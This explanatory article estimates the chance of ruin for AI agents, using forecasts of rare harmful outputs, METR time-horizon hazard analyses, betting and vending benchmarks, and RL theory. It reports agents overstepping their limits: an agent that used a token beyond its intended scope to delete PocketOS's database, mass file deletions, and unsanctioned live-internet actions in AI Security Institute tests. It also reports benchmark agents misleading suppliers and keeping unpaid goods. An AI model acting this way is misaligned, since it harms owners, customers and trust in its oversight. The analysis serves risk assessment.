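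Testers need fewer trials if they learn more from each one. An ordinary test records only whether a model misbehaved, so it treats a prompt that nearly produced a dangerous answer the same as one that never could. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the probability that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour (its "elicitation probability"). When the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can compute this from the model's own word probabilities, without waiting for the model to write it. Otherwise they estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt.

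If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

This is one minus the survival formula, with a different hazard for each prompt. Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment is likely to include prompts with higher probabilities than any in the test. To forecast these higher probabilities, Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, −log(−log p). According to a result from extreme value theory, the highest scores rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

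In the main experiments, a language model wrote prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the researchers tested several Claude models on them. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of prompts they tried, forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits one bell-shaped curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

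A factor of ten is still a wide margin of error for deciding whether to release an agent, since a forecast of a 1 percent chance of ruin would be consistent with a true chance of 10 percent. Jones and colleagues also tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation, and drew both sets of prompts from the same source. In real use, the prompts can come to differ from those in the evaluation, because users change their habits and attackers look for prompts that work.

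The method is harder to apply to an agent's actions than to a single answer. Whether an agent erases a database may depend on dozens of earlier steps, and estimating the probability of erasure through repeated runs would take much of the effort of ordinary testing. More efficient sampling may help. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a technique that searches a model's internal activations for rare events and could supply the small probabilities required for Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

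### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Fatal failures are too rare to test whether a constant hazard is a realistic assumption, so the test has to use ordinary failures, even though an agent that fails a programming task can usually try again. The best-known data come from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the agent completes half the time. The 80 percent horizon is defined the same way for tasks the agent completes 80 percent of the time, and is always shorter.

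Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need. The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two. The 80 percent horizon should be

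ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

times the 50 percent one, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, the two measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the estimates were.

Later ratios were mostly lower. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon at a little over one hour, a ratio of about a tenth. With a constant hazard, the 80 percent horizon would have been nearly four hours. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) reports that only one of 20 models in METR's newer data had a fitted curve implying a ratio above a quarter.

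A falling hazard would explain this. If most failures come early in a task, an agent that gets through the first stretch will probably finish, but even fairly short tasks carry much of the risk. An analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded Ord that the hazard falls, and in February 2026 he withdrew his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−(t/λ)^k). The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is smaller. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for humans was 0.37.

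For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, the two models imply very different horizons at higher success rates.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull curve with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 31 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 37 s |

### Falling hazards or different tasks?

Another explanation for the low ratios, which Ord raised in a footnote to his first paper, is that some tasks may be easier than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the rest. Across all the tasks, its 50 percent horizon is 4.9 hours and its 80 percent horizon is 44 minutes. The ratio is 0.15, the same as for a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, even though the hazard within each task is constant.

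In METR's data, success rates differ widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, six runs of the same task would have all agreed only about 3 percent of the time.

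Zhao proves that we cannot tell the two explanations apart from a success curve of the kind METR fits when the ratio is a quarter or less. Some mixture of tasks with constant hazards will always produce the same curve, as will some mixture of tasks with rising hazards. But repeated runs of the same task can help. If the hazard within each task is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task of the same kind succeeds, because the total hazard is the same. If the hazard falls within a task, the single run with the same chance of success will be longer than two hours, and if the hazard rises, it will be shorter.

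When Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs, he found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the matching task was clearly less than twice as long, which points to a rising hazard. This result could occur if early mistakes cause later ones, or if a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. The runs are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

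The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile. In the newer data, it disappears for all ten leading models when Zhao includes only tasks for which METR timed people rather than estimating how long they would take. The test also assumes that long tasks vary in difficulty as much as short ones, which nobody has verified. The test still weakens the case for a falling hazard, because a mixture of tasks can produce curves like those Hamilton fitted even if the hazard doesn't fall within any task.

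Some of the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons may come from how they are measured. METR's curve allows almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few careless mistakes on easy ones flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at everything under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours and its 80 percent horizon rose to over two hours. Measurements on long tasks are also uncertain, because in January 2026 METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

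Under the mixture explanation, an agent that completes 99 percent of a varied set of tasks may fail on the remaining 1 percent every time. Its overall success rate is then a poor guide to how it will do on one particular job. An owner worried about ruin would learn more by running that job repeatedly in a safe copy of the environment than by testing more kinds of task.

None of these curves extends reliably to the success rates needed when a failure can be fatal. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's own type of curve fit the existing data about equally well, but the Weibull curve's 99 percent horizon is only a twentieth as long. A 99 percent success rate also still allows one failure in a hundred. An owner who accepts a 1 percent chance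 of ruin over 10,000 actions can allow only about one fatal failure per million actions, a rate 10,000 times lower.

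## What AI agents have done with irreversible actions and with money

To use the survival formula, an owner has to know how often an agent's actions are fatal, and public evidence does not show this directly. News reports describe serious losses but leave out the actions that went well, and usage statistics count actions but not losses. Simulations record both, but usually with imaginary money.

### Deleted databases and files

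On 24 April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent destroyed the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single API call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Some rental firms then could not find records for people who had arrived to collect a car.

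The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of a system for trying out changes. According to Techzine, a technology news site, a problem with credentials blocked the task, and the agent reached the real data by using an access token that PocketOS had meant for a limited purpose. But the token gave broad powers over the company's Railway account, and Railway deleted the storage volume, which also held the backups, without asking for confirmation.

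It is unclear how much data PocketOS recovered. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported within days that the company had restored a partial backup but significant gaps remained. Techzine describes hours of disruption, reconstruction by hand, and months of data that the company could not fully recover. Neither gives a figure, and early reports don't cover any data that the company or Railway recovered later.

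PocketOS survived, so the deletion did not ruin the company. If it had also kept a copy of its data from the previous night on a separate volume, it would have lost at most a day of bookings. Instead, its newest restore point was months old, and it lost whatever it could not rebuild from other records.

Most of what is known comes from the founder, Jer Crane, who blamed the whole industry's safeguards and said he had contacted lawyers. He also published the agent's "confession" that it had guessed instead of checking. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of a mistake without any record of what produced it. The token, the missing confirmation step and the shared volume are better explanations, because changing any one of them could have prevented or reduced the loss.

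TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, from September 2026, reports a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim rests on one Reddit post, which its author has since deleted. The developer lost a few hours' work at most if there were copies in a version-control system on another machine, but the loss may have been permanent if the only copies were in that folder. Similarly, if the raw footage survives for a television edit reported wiped in October 2026, editors can cut the programme again, though this would take time.

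These incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many times agents have taken actions that could destroy data, or what fraction of victims went public. Three reports would mean three destructive errors per million such actions if agents had taken a million and every victim had gone public, but three per 100 million if agents had taken a billion and one victim in ten had gone public. Journalists also choose dramatic cases and rarely report a deletion that someone reverses in five minutes.

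The incidents are more informative about how little time a person has to intervene. Claude Code reportedly deleted about 470 files a second, so a developer who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost about 4,700. At PocketOS, a single command caused the loss, so a person could have prevented it only by refusing the command before it ran.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public interface for developers in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is one step in which a model uses something outside itself, for example to run code or send a message. Claude classified the calls. About 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80 percent appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted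 permissions.

If 0.8 percent were the hazard, an agent would have a 99.97 percent chance of ruin within 1,000 calls. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and most emails do no harm. The hazard per call is a product of three numbers:

share of calls that are irreversible × chance that an irreversible call is a mistake × chance that such a mistake is fatal.

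Anthropic estimated only the first of the three. The chance of ruin over a million calls is 0.8 percent if the other two are each one in 1,000, and 55 percent if they are each one in 100.

Humans were not involved in 27 percent of calls, and 0.8 percent of calls were irreversible. The share that were both could be anywhere from zero, if people check every irreversible call, to 0.8 percent, if they check none. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.2 percent, but that is right only if they are unrelated. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the real shares with human involvement are probably lower.

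Estimates of rare categories are also sensitive to classification errors. If Claude had wrongly labelled one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.8 percent. Whether an action can be undone also often depends on facts that do not appear in the call. The command that erased PocketOS's volume would have been largely reversible at a company with recent backups elsewhere.

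Anthropic could not link calls from the same customer's agent into a single session, and some of the riskiest calls appeared to come from security tests. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as those that write software. An average over the sample may hide a few dangerous deployments.

Anthropic has better information on Claude Code because it can follow whole sessions there. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent instead of approving each action. A user who is watching could stop a 103-second deletion partway through, but would have little chance of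 stopping one that takes a single call.

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 runs with safeguards switched off. The actions occurred in 10 of the runs, or 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.5 to 14 percent.

With a rate of 8 percent per run, the survival formula gives a 57 percent chance that at least one of ten similar runs includes an unsanctioned action. This is not the chance of ruin, because an unsanctioned action need not cause lasting harm. The rate also doesn't apply to a product with its safeguards on. The 19 actions were not independent. They occurred in only 10 of the 122 runs, but if they had fallen at random, about 18 runs would have contained at least one. A run that has already produced one unsanctioned action seems more likely to produce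 another, so counting runs is safer than counting actions.

### A football season with £220

Money is easier to study because everyone can see when a bankroll reaches zero. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), five language models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with five runs per model. Each model started with £220. On each of 120 matchdays, it saw the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds, and it could write and run its own forecasting software using results going back to 1993. Its reward was the change in the logarithm of its money, the quantity that Kelly stakes maximize. It had to bet at least a penny each matchday.

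| Model | Average return | Runs that ended with nothing | Stakes it actually used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | 0 of 5 | 4–8% of its money; pennies for much of one run |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | 0 of 5 | 15–25% of the Kelly amount |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | 1 of 5 | 5% of its money, quarter Kelly or full Kelly |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | 3 of 5 | Flat sums, or 5–10% of the Kelly amount |
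| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | 2 of 5 | Mostly improvised flat sums |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, mainly because the models' estimates were bad. On the bets they placed, all five models' probabilities were less accurate on average than those implied by the odds, and the odds also included a bookmaker's margin of about 5 percent. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no edge and bet a penny at a time on 60 percent of matchdays.

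Without an edge, how much a bettor lost then depended on the size of the stakes. Suppose a bettor places 115 bets, the average number GPT-5.4 placed, on even chances at odds that include the 5 percent margin. On a typical path, the bettor loses about 6 percent over the season by staking 1 percent of current wealth each time, about 34 percent by staking 5 percent, and about 96 percent by staking 20 percent.

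The first matchday shows what happens when a model trusts a bad estimate. In one run, Opus 4.6's software gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1 percent chance of beating the champions, Manchester City. The odds were 8 to 1 including the stake, which implied 12.5 percent. At the software's estimate, the full Kelly stake was

(7 × 0.401 − 0.599)/7 ≈ 0.32,

or 32 percent of the bankroll. Opus used a quarter of that and bet £17 on Burnley, plus £11 on a draw and on a low score. It lost all £28, about 13 percent of its money, on one match. Quarter Kelly limited the damage, but the right stake was zero. Opus then rebuilt its software to lean more on the bookmakers' odds, and its bankroll recovered from a low of £135 to £219.

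Other runs had good staking rules but did not follow them. In 7 of the 25 runs, the model wrote code for Kelly stakes and never used it when betting. One of these, a Gemini run, bet a flat £10 each time, though its starting money covered only 22 losing bets. Another Gemini run placed thirteen bets at once, worth 38 percent of its money, and never recovered. A third decided to accept bets on which its own software calculated an expected loss of 10 percent.

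Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes, but in one run it sent about fifty broken commands in a row, and a malformed call then put 98 percent of the bankroll on Burnley against Luton. In another run it declared the season over 39 times while its money fell from £220 to £40. Models declared the season over too early in 8 of the 25 runs. In these failures of coherence, the models lost track of what they were doing. The faults overlap in most runs, so the counts do not show how much of each loss each fault caused.

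Grady and colleagues found some evidence that the models were capable of using better methods. When they gave Opus 4.6 the checklist that experts had used to grade the strategies, it lost an average of only 0.7 percent over three further runs. A person with two years' experience of football modelling, who had a week to prepare, made 5.1 percent from 39 bets. That person's own probabilities implied a 38 percent chance of losing money over the season, so the profit is weak evidence of skill. All 25 original runs used the same matches, so an unusual season would have affected every model.

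The models had probably seen the season's results in training, which ought to have helped them. In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled Manchester City's 3–0 win at Burnley in its reasoning, but then followed its forecasting software as instructed. Grady and colleagues saw no sign of cheating, and the models' losses support that conclusion. The five models date from early 2026 or before, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

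### Choosing again after a loss

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) uses a slot machine game, which requires no forecasting. Each bet has a 30 percent chance of paying three times the stake, so it loses 10 percent of the stake on average, and the best plan is to walk away with the starting $100. The word "addiction" in the title refers only to patterns of betting, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that a model craves anything.

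One study tested six older and mostly small models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA-3.1-8B. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose any stake from $5 to $100. The models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1 percent of games with fixed bets and in 5 to 72 percent of games when they chose the stake.

Larger bets explain only part of this. Lee and colleagues ran a second comparison with three of the models, in which the fixed bet equalled the highest stake the model could choose. The models that chose their stakes still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average, even though they could bet less. A test with LLaMA-3.1-8B then added one freedom at a time:

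| What the model could do | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Accept a fixed $70 stake or stop | 2% |
| Choose a stake up to $70 once, then keep it | 5% |
| Choose a stake up to $70 every round | 85% |
| Choose a stake up to its whole balance every round | 80% |

When LLaMA could not change its stake, it usually stopped at its first loss. When it could choose the stake, it played about 16 rounds. The extra rounds matter because someone who bets $10 each time and never stops will lose the $100 after 100 bets on average, while someone who quits after one loss can't go bankrupt at that stake. Some of the gap between the two conditions also comes from games in which the model never bet. In a related test of 100 fixed-stake games per model, LLaMA bet in only 56 and Gemma-2-9B in only 21.

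Lee and colleagues say loss-chasing happens at the choice of stake after a loss. After a single loss, models that could choose their stake raised it by 58 percent as a share of their balance. With bets fixed at $10, the smaller balance raised that share by only 10 percent.

In a second game, asking a model to set its own profit target roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19 to 36 percent. The models also chose the riskiest gamble more often, though its expected loss was the same as the safest gamble's. That choice can be rational, since bold bets give the best chance of reaching a target against bad odds. But in almost half of these games the models raised the target while playing, so reaching it would not have made them stop.

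The models did not go bankrupt by maximizing expected value. The bet loses 10 percent on average, so a one-step calculation is enough to reject it. Explicitly telling the models to maximize expected value also narrowed the gap between fixed and chosen stakes in every model that had such a gap. Current models may do much better, since none of the six is close to the frontier in 2026.

### Running a shop

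A business can fail in more ways than a bettor, because it also has to order stock, set prices and pay its bills on time. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models run a simulated vending machine. Every model had some runs that went badly off course, with no clear link to when its memory of the conversation filled up. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost track of what it could still do, rather than making a bad bet. Unable to stock the machine, it searched for a support team that did not exist, emailed executives about an imminent collapse and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation continued to charge it, it sent an emergency message about unauthorized fees.

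*Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of the start-up Andon Labs' original *Vending-Bench*, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model starts with $500 and pays a $2 fee every day for a simulated year. If it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends. Doing nothing also leads to ruin, because $500 covers only 250 days of fees.

Newer models do much better on Vending-Bench. GPT-6 Astra led the ranking in September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The older Grok 4.3 lost 93 percent of its starting money and finished with an average of $35. Even the best score is about a quarter of the $63,000 that a strong human strategy could earn, according to an Andon Labs estimate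 cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

These scores are averages over five or six runs, which could hide a bankruptcy. Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,074 on GPT-6 Astra's average, which rules out a bankruptcy in those runs, because a single run ending at zero would have made the spread several times larger. But five runs without a bankruptcy are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true bankruptcy rate as high as 45 percent, so on their own they are too few to show that the risk of ruin is low. Andon Labs also offers a ranking by geometric mean, which is zero if even one run ends with nothing.

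When weaker models lose money in this simulation, the cause is often bad judgement. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on GPT-5.1, which trusted its suppliers too much. The model bought soda at $2.40 a can and once paid a supplier that turned out to be out of business. The best models found good prices and worked at a steady pace all year.

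An agent can end with a high balance and leave its owner with liabilities. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. The score counts only money in the bank at the end of the year, so it leaves out lawsuits and lost suppliers and customers.

An agent that runs one machine well may still do badly with a larger business. *AutoVend* (2026) gives agents a network of machines with a shared warehouse and charges them for each restocking visit. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple set of fixed rules for managing stock.

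Agents have done worse with real customers than with simulated ones. In December 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists tested a kiosk that a Claude agent ran with $1,000. Futurism reports that the agent bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that reporters manipulated it into giving away its whole stock. Each reporter could learn from what had worked on the agent before, so its risk of ruin depended on its customers as well as on the model.

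Andon Labs has since given another Claude agent, called Luna, a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, two human employees, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Slashdot relays a report from September 2026 that the shop is losing money fast. If the rent comes out of the $100,000, rent alone would use it up in just over 13 months. For Andon Labs, which opened the shop as an experiment, an empty account would be a loss but not ruin, because the company could refill it or close the shop. The credit card makes the possible loss harder to limit, because the agent can spend more than the account holds.

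## Agents trained to maximize expected reward

The betting and shopkeeping agents lost money mainly through bad forecasts and lapses of attention. An agent can also lose everything by learning exactly what its designers reward. A reinforcement learning agent gradually adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, to raise its expected total reward,

E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T],

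where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step. Because this is an average over many runs, a few spectacular ones can make up for any number of failures.

### When rewards are ergodic

In their 2026 review, Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic if its ensemble average at every step almost surely equals its time average along any single run. They prove that a fixed policy produces ergodic rewards if the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other without falling into a fixed cycle, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. They also assume that each reward depends only on the latest move and that the starting state is drawn from the long-run distribution of states.

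Many real environments fail these conditions. When wealth compounds, today's reward depends on all the earlier ones. Treating wealth as part of the state doesn't solve the problem, because the distribution of wealth keeps spreading out and never stabilizes. The same policy can also earn different amounts at different times, either because the environment changes or because other agents in it are still learning. And a destroyed robot can't return to any earlier state.

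Rewards can be ergodic even when their running total is not, and the two are easy to confuse. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that moves at random between two states and earns +1 in one and −1 in the other. The paper calls these rewards non-ergodic because their total can wander arbitrarily far from zero. But the rewards themselves are ergodic, because the total typically grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the average reward per step converges to zero, which is also the expected reward.

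### A standard algorithm plays the coin game

The 2023 paper's main experiment uses the compounding coin game, in which heads increases the stake by 50 percent and tails reduces it by 40 percent. The agent starts with 100 and chooses what share of its wealth to stake in each round. Baumann and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that repeatedly shifts a policy towards actions that turned out better than expected. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the trained policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. They then repeated the experiment with two other rewards.

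| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

With the ordinary reward, the typical run lost almost everything. Average wealth was also lower than with the other two rewards, although the agent was supposed to maximize expected wealth. When Baumann and colleagues ran the same policy a million times, the average rose to about 48,000, because a million runs include lucky ones that rarely occur in a hundred. They think similar luck in a few training episodes led PPO to overvalue large stakes.

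PPO did not find the best policy for either goal. Staking everything maximizes expected wealth but would have left a median of about 10⁻²¹, so PPO learned to stake less than that. For the logarithmic reward, the best policy is the Kelly stake of 25 percent, which would have given a median of about 49,800. PPO's results match a constant stake of about 10 percent, which is less risky but grows wealth more slowly. Results varied between training runs, and agents with a transformed reward sometimes learned to stake nothing.

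### Why average-reward learning does not help

Average-reward learning sounds like a solution, because its goal is the highest reward per step over an unlimited time. But it still takes the expected value first and lets time run afterwards. If the agent stakes a share F of its wealth in every round, its expected gain per round over T rounds is

100 × ((1 + 0.05F)^T − 1) / T.

Over 100 rounds, the expected total reward is about 130 for an agent that stakes everything and 2.5 for one that stakes a quarter. Average-reward learning therefore favors the ruinous stake, as the ordinary objective does.

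Averaging the gains along one path instead of taking the expected value would not be enough either. An agent that stakes everything eventually loses its 100, and 100 divided by an ever larger number of rounds approaches zero. An agent that never bets also gains zero per round. The long-run average is therefore the same whether an agent goes broke or never bets, while the growth rate differs.

### Learning a transformation of rewards

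The logarithm suits the coin game because gains and losses are proportional to wealth. In most environments nobody knows the right function in advance, so Baumann and colleagues estimate it from data. They record a run and note, at each step, the total reward so far and the square of the next change. A smooth curve through these points gives m(u), the typical squared change when the total is u. The transformation is

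h(x) = ∫ du / √m(u),

with the integral running up to x. A change in the total therefore counts for less at levels where changes are usually large, and the agent learns from changes in h instead of changes in the total.

In the coin game with everything staked, the squared change is 0.25u² after heads and 0.16u² after tails. The average is 0.205u², and its square root is about 0.45u. The method therefore gives h(x) as ln(x)/0.45 plus a constant, without anyone having specified a logarithm in advance.

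The wrong function can make an agent too cautious. Researchers who want cautious agents often use an exponential transformation. In the coin game, Baumann and colleagues found that an agent trained with the cautious version of this transformation consistently learned not to bet, which avoids ruin but gives up all growth.

They also tested the learned transformation on two standard control tasks, changing the equipment between training and testing. In one, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the transformation helped slightly when the pole was twice as long. In the other, a jointed arm reaches for a target, and only the agent with the transformation coped when one of the arm's links was 50 percent longer. The arm has no compounding wealth to lose, so this result is better evidence that the method withstands changed conditions than that it prevents ruin.

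The method can update the policy only after recording a whole run, and its transformation depends only on the total reward, not on the situation. It also can't detect a danger that never appeared in the data. If a delivery robot has a 1 percent chance of destruction on each trip, a record of twenty successful trips contains no sign of that risk.

### Adding growth to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the usual objective but add a second term. Their agent maximizes

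(1 − λ) × expected total reward + λ × growth rate,

where the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1, and later rewards in the first term count for less. For wealth that rises by an average fraction μ per step, with random fluctuations of size σ, the growth rate is about μ − σ²/2. In the coin game with everything staked, μ is 0.05 and σ is 0.45, which gives −0.051, close to the exact −0.053. Larger fluctuations lower the growth rate even when the average gain stays the same.

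An agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know μ or σ, so Sheng and Baumann use a substitute calculated from its rewards. They add up N consecutive rewards, take the Nth root of the sum's absolute value, and restore the sign. They tested the method on landing a simulated spacecraft, with N = 2, and on the pole and cart, with N = 5. In the landing task, the typical result over 100 episodes was better than with ordinary learning for every positive λ they tried. In the pole and cart task, it was better for most values. In the 2026 review, an agent that used only the growth term also learned to win the coin game.

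However, the substitute is a poor measure of growth when N is small. With N = 2, it is the square root of the sum of two rewards, so a loss of 100 counts only ten times as much as a loss of 1. Someone worried about ruin would want it to count more than a hundred times as much. The improvement in the landing task may therefore come from damping extreme rewards, which can make learning steadier, rather than from pursuing growth.

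Sheng and Baumann's proofs also assume that the agent can reach any state from any other, which rules out absorbing states. So far, the method works only when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, and users have to tune both λ and N.

### Repeating the bet during training

Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, leave the reward alone and change the training. In their first task, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2. A risky action doubles it, or halves it with probability p. The two actions have the same expected value when

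1.2 = 0.5p + 2(1 − p),

which gives p = 53 percent. They have the same growth rate when

1.2 = 0.5^p × 2^(1−p),

which gives p = 37 percent. Between these two values, an agent that maximizes expected wealth takes the risk and an agent that maximizes growth refuses it.

The agents switched to the safe action near 53 percent when each training episode contained a single decision. The switching point moved towards 37 percent when an episode contained several rounds and wealth carried over between them.

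In a second task, agents chose what share of their wealth to put into an investment that either tripled or lost 80 percent. At even odds the Kelly stake is 37.5 percent, which makes wealth grow by about 11 percent a round on a typical path. Staking everything has the highest expected value but loses about 23 percent a round on a typical path. Agents trained on single rounds learned to stake close to all or nothing. As Verbruggen and colleagues lengthened the episodes, up to 20 rounds, the learned stakes came close to the Kelly stake.

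This result is surprising because staking everything maximizes expected final wealth however long the episode is. But as episodes get longer, the runs that make the expected value so high become rarer in training. For an agent that stakes everything for 20 rounds at even odds, about 64 percent of expected final wealth comes from runs with at least 19 wins, and only one run in 50,000 has that many. Even if the agent staked everything in all of its 100,000 training episodes, it would see about two such runs.

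The method therefore seems to work because training is too short for the agent to learn the true expected value. Longer training or an algorithm that makes more use of rare successes could weaken the effect. PPO's failure in the coin game may be an example, if Baumann and colleagues are right that a few lucky episodes skewed its training.

Baumann and colleagues note that researchers have applied all three remedies only in fairly simple environments. None of these experiments trained a language model. Grady and colleagues' football test scored finished language models on the logarithm of their money, but did not use that score to train them.

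### Exploring where some actions are fatal

An agent can learn from a loss only if it survives the loss or if the loss happens in a simulation. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied what happens without that assumption.

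Their theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents. In any environment that a computer could simulate, such an agent eventually does about as well as any agent could from its current position. This is a fairly low standard, because an agent in a trap meets it if no agent could do better from inside the trap.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for such an agent, any event will almost surely either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible when the agent stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause it with more than some minimum probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will almost surely end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that its destruction has become inaccessible. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but a person or an autopilot would have to lose many abilities before self-destruction became impossible.

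The proof starts with an agent that tries some plan five times and never again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second environment could be identical up to that point, but give the highest possible reward forever after a sixth attempt. The agent's experience would be the same in both environments, so it would never make the sixth attempt in the second one either, and would miss the reward. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must keep repeating every plan for as long as the opportunity recurs. If each attempt at one of those plans has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

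The argument's one condition on the real environment is that no course of action earns nearly the highest possible reward forever. An agent that found such a course could stop exploring.

One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

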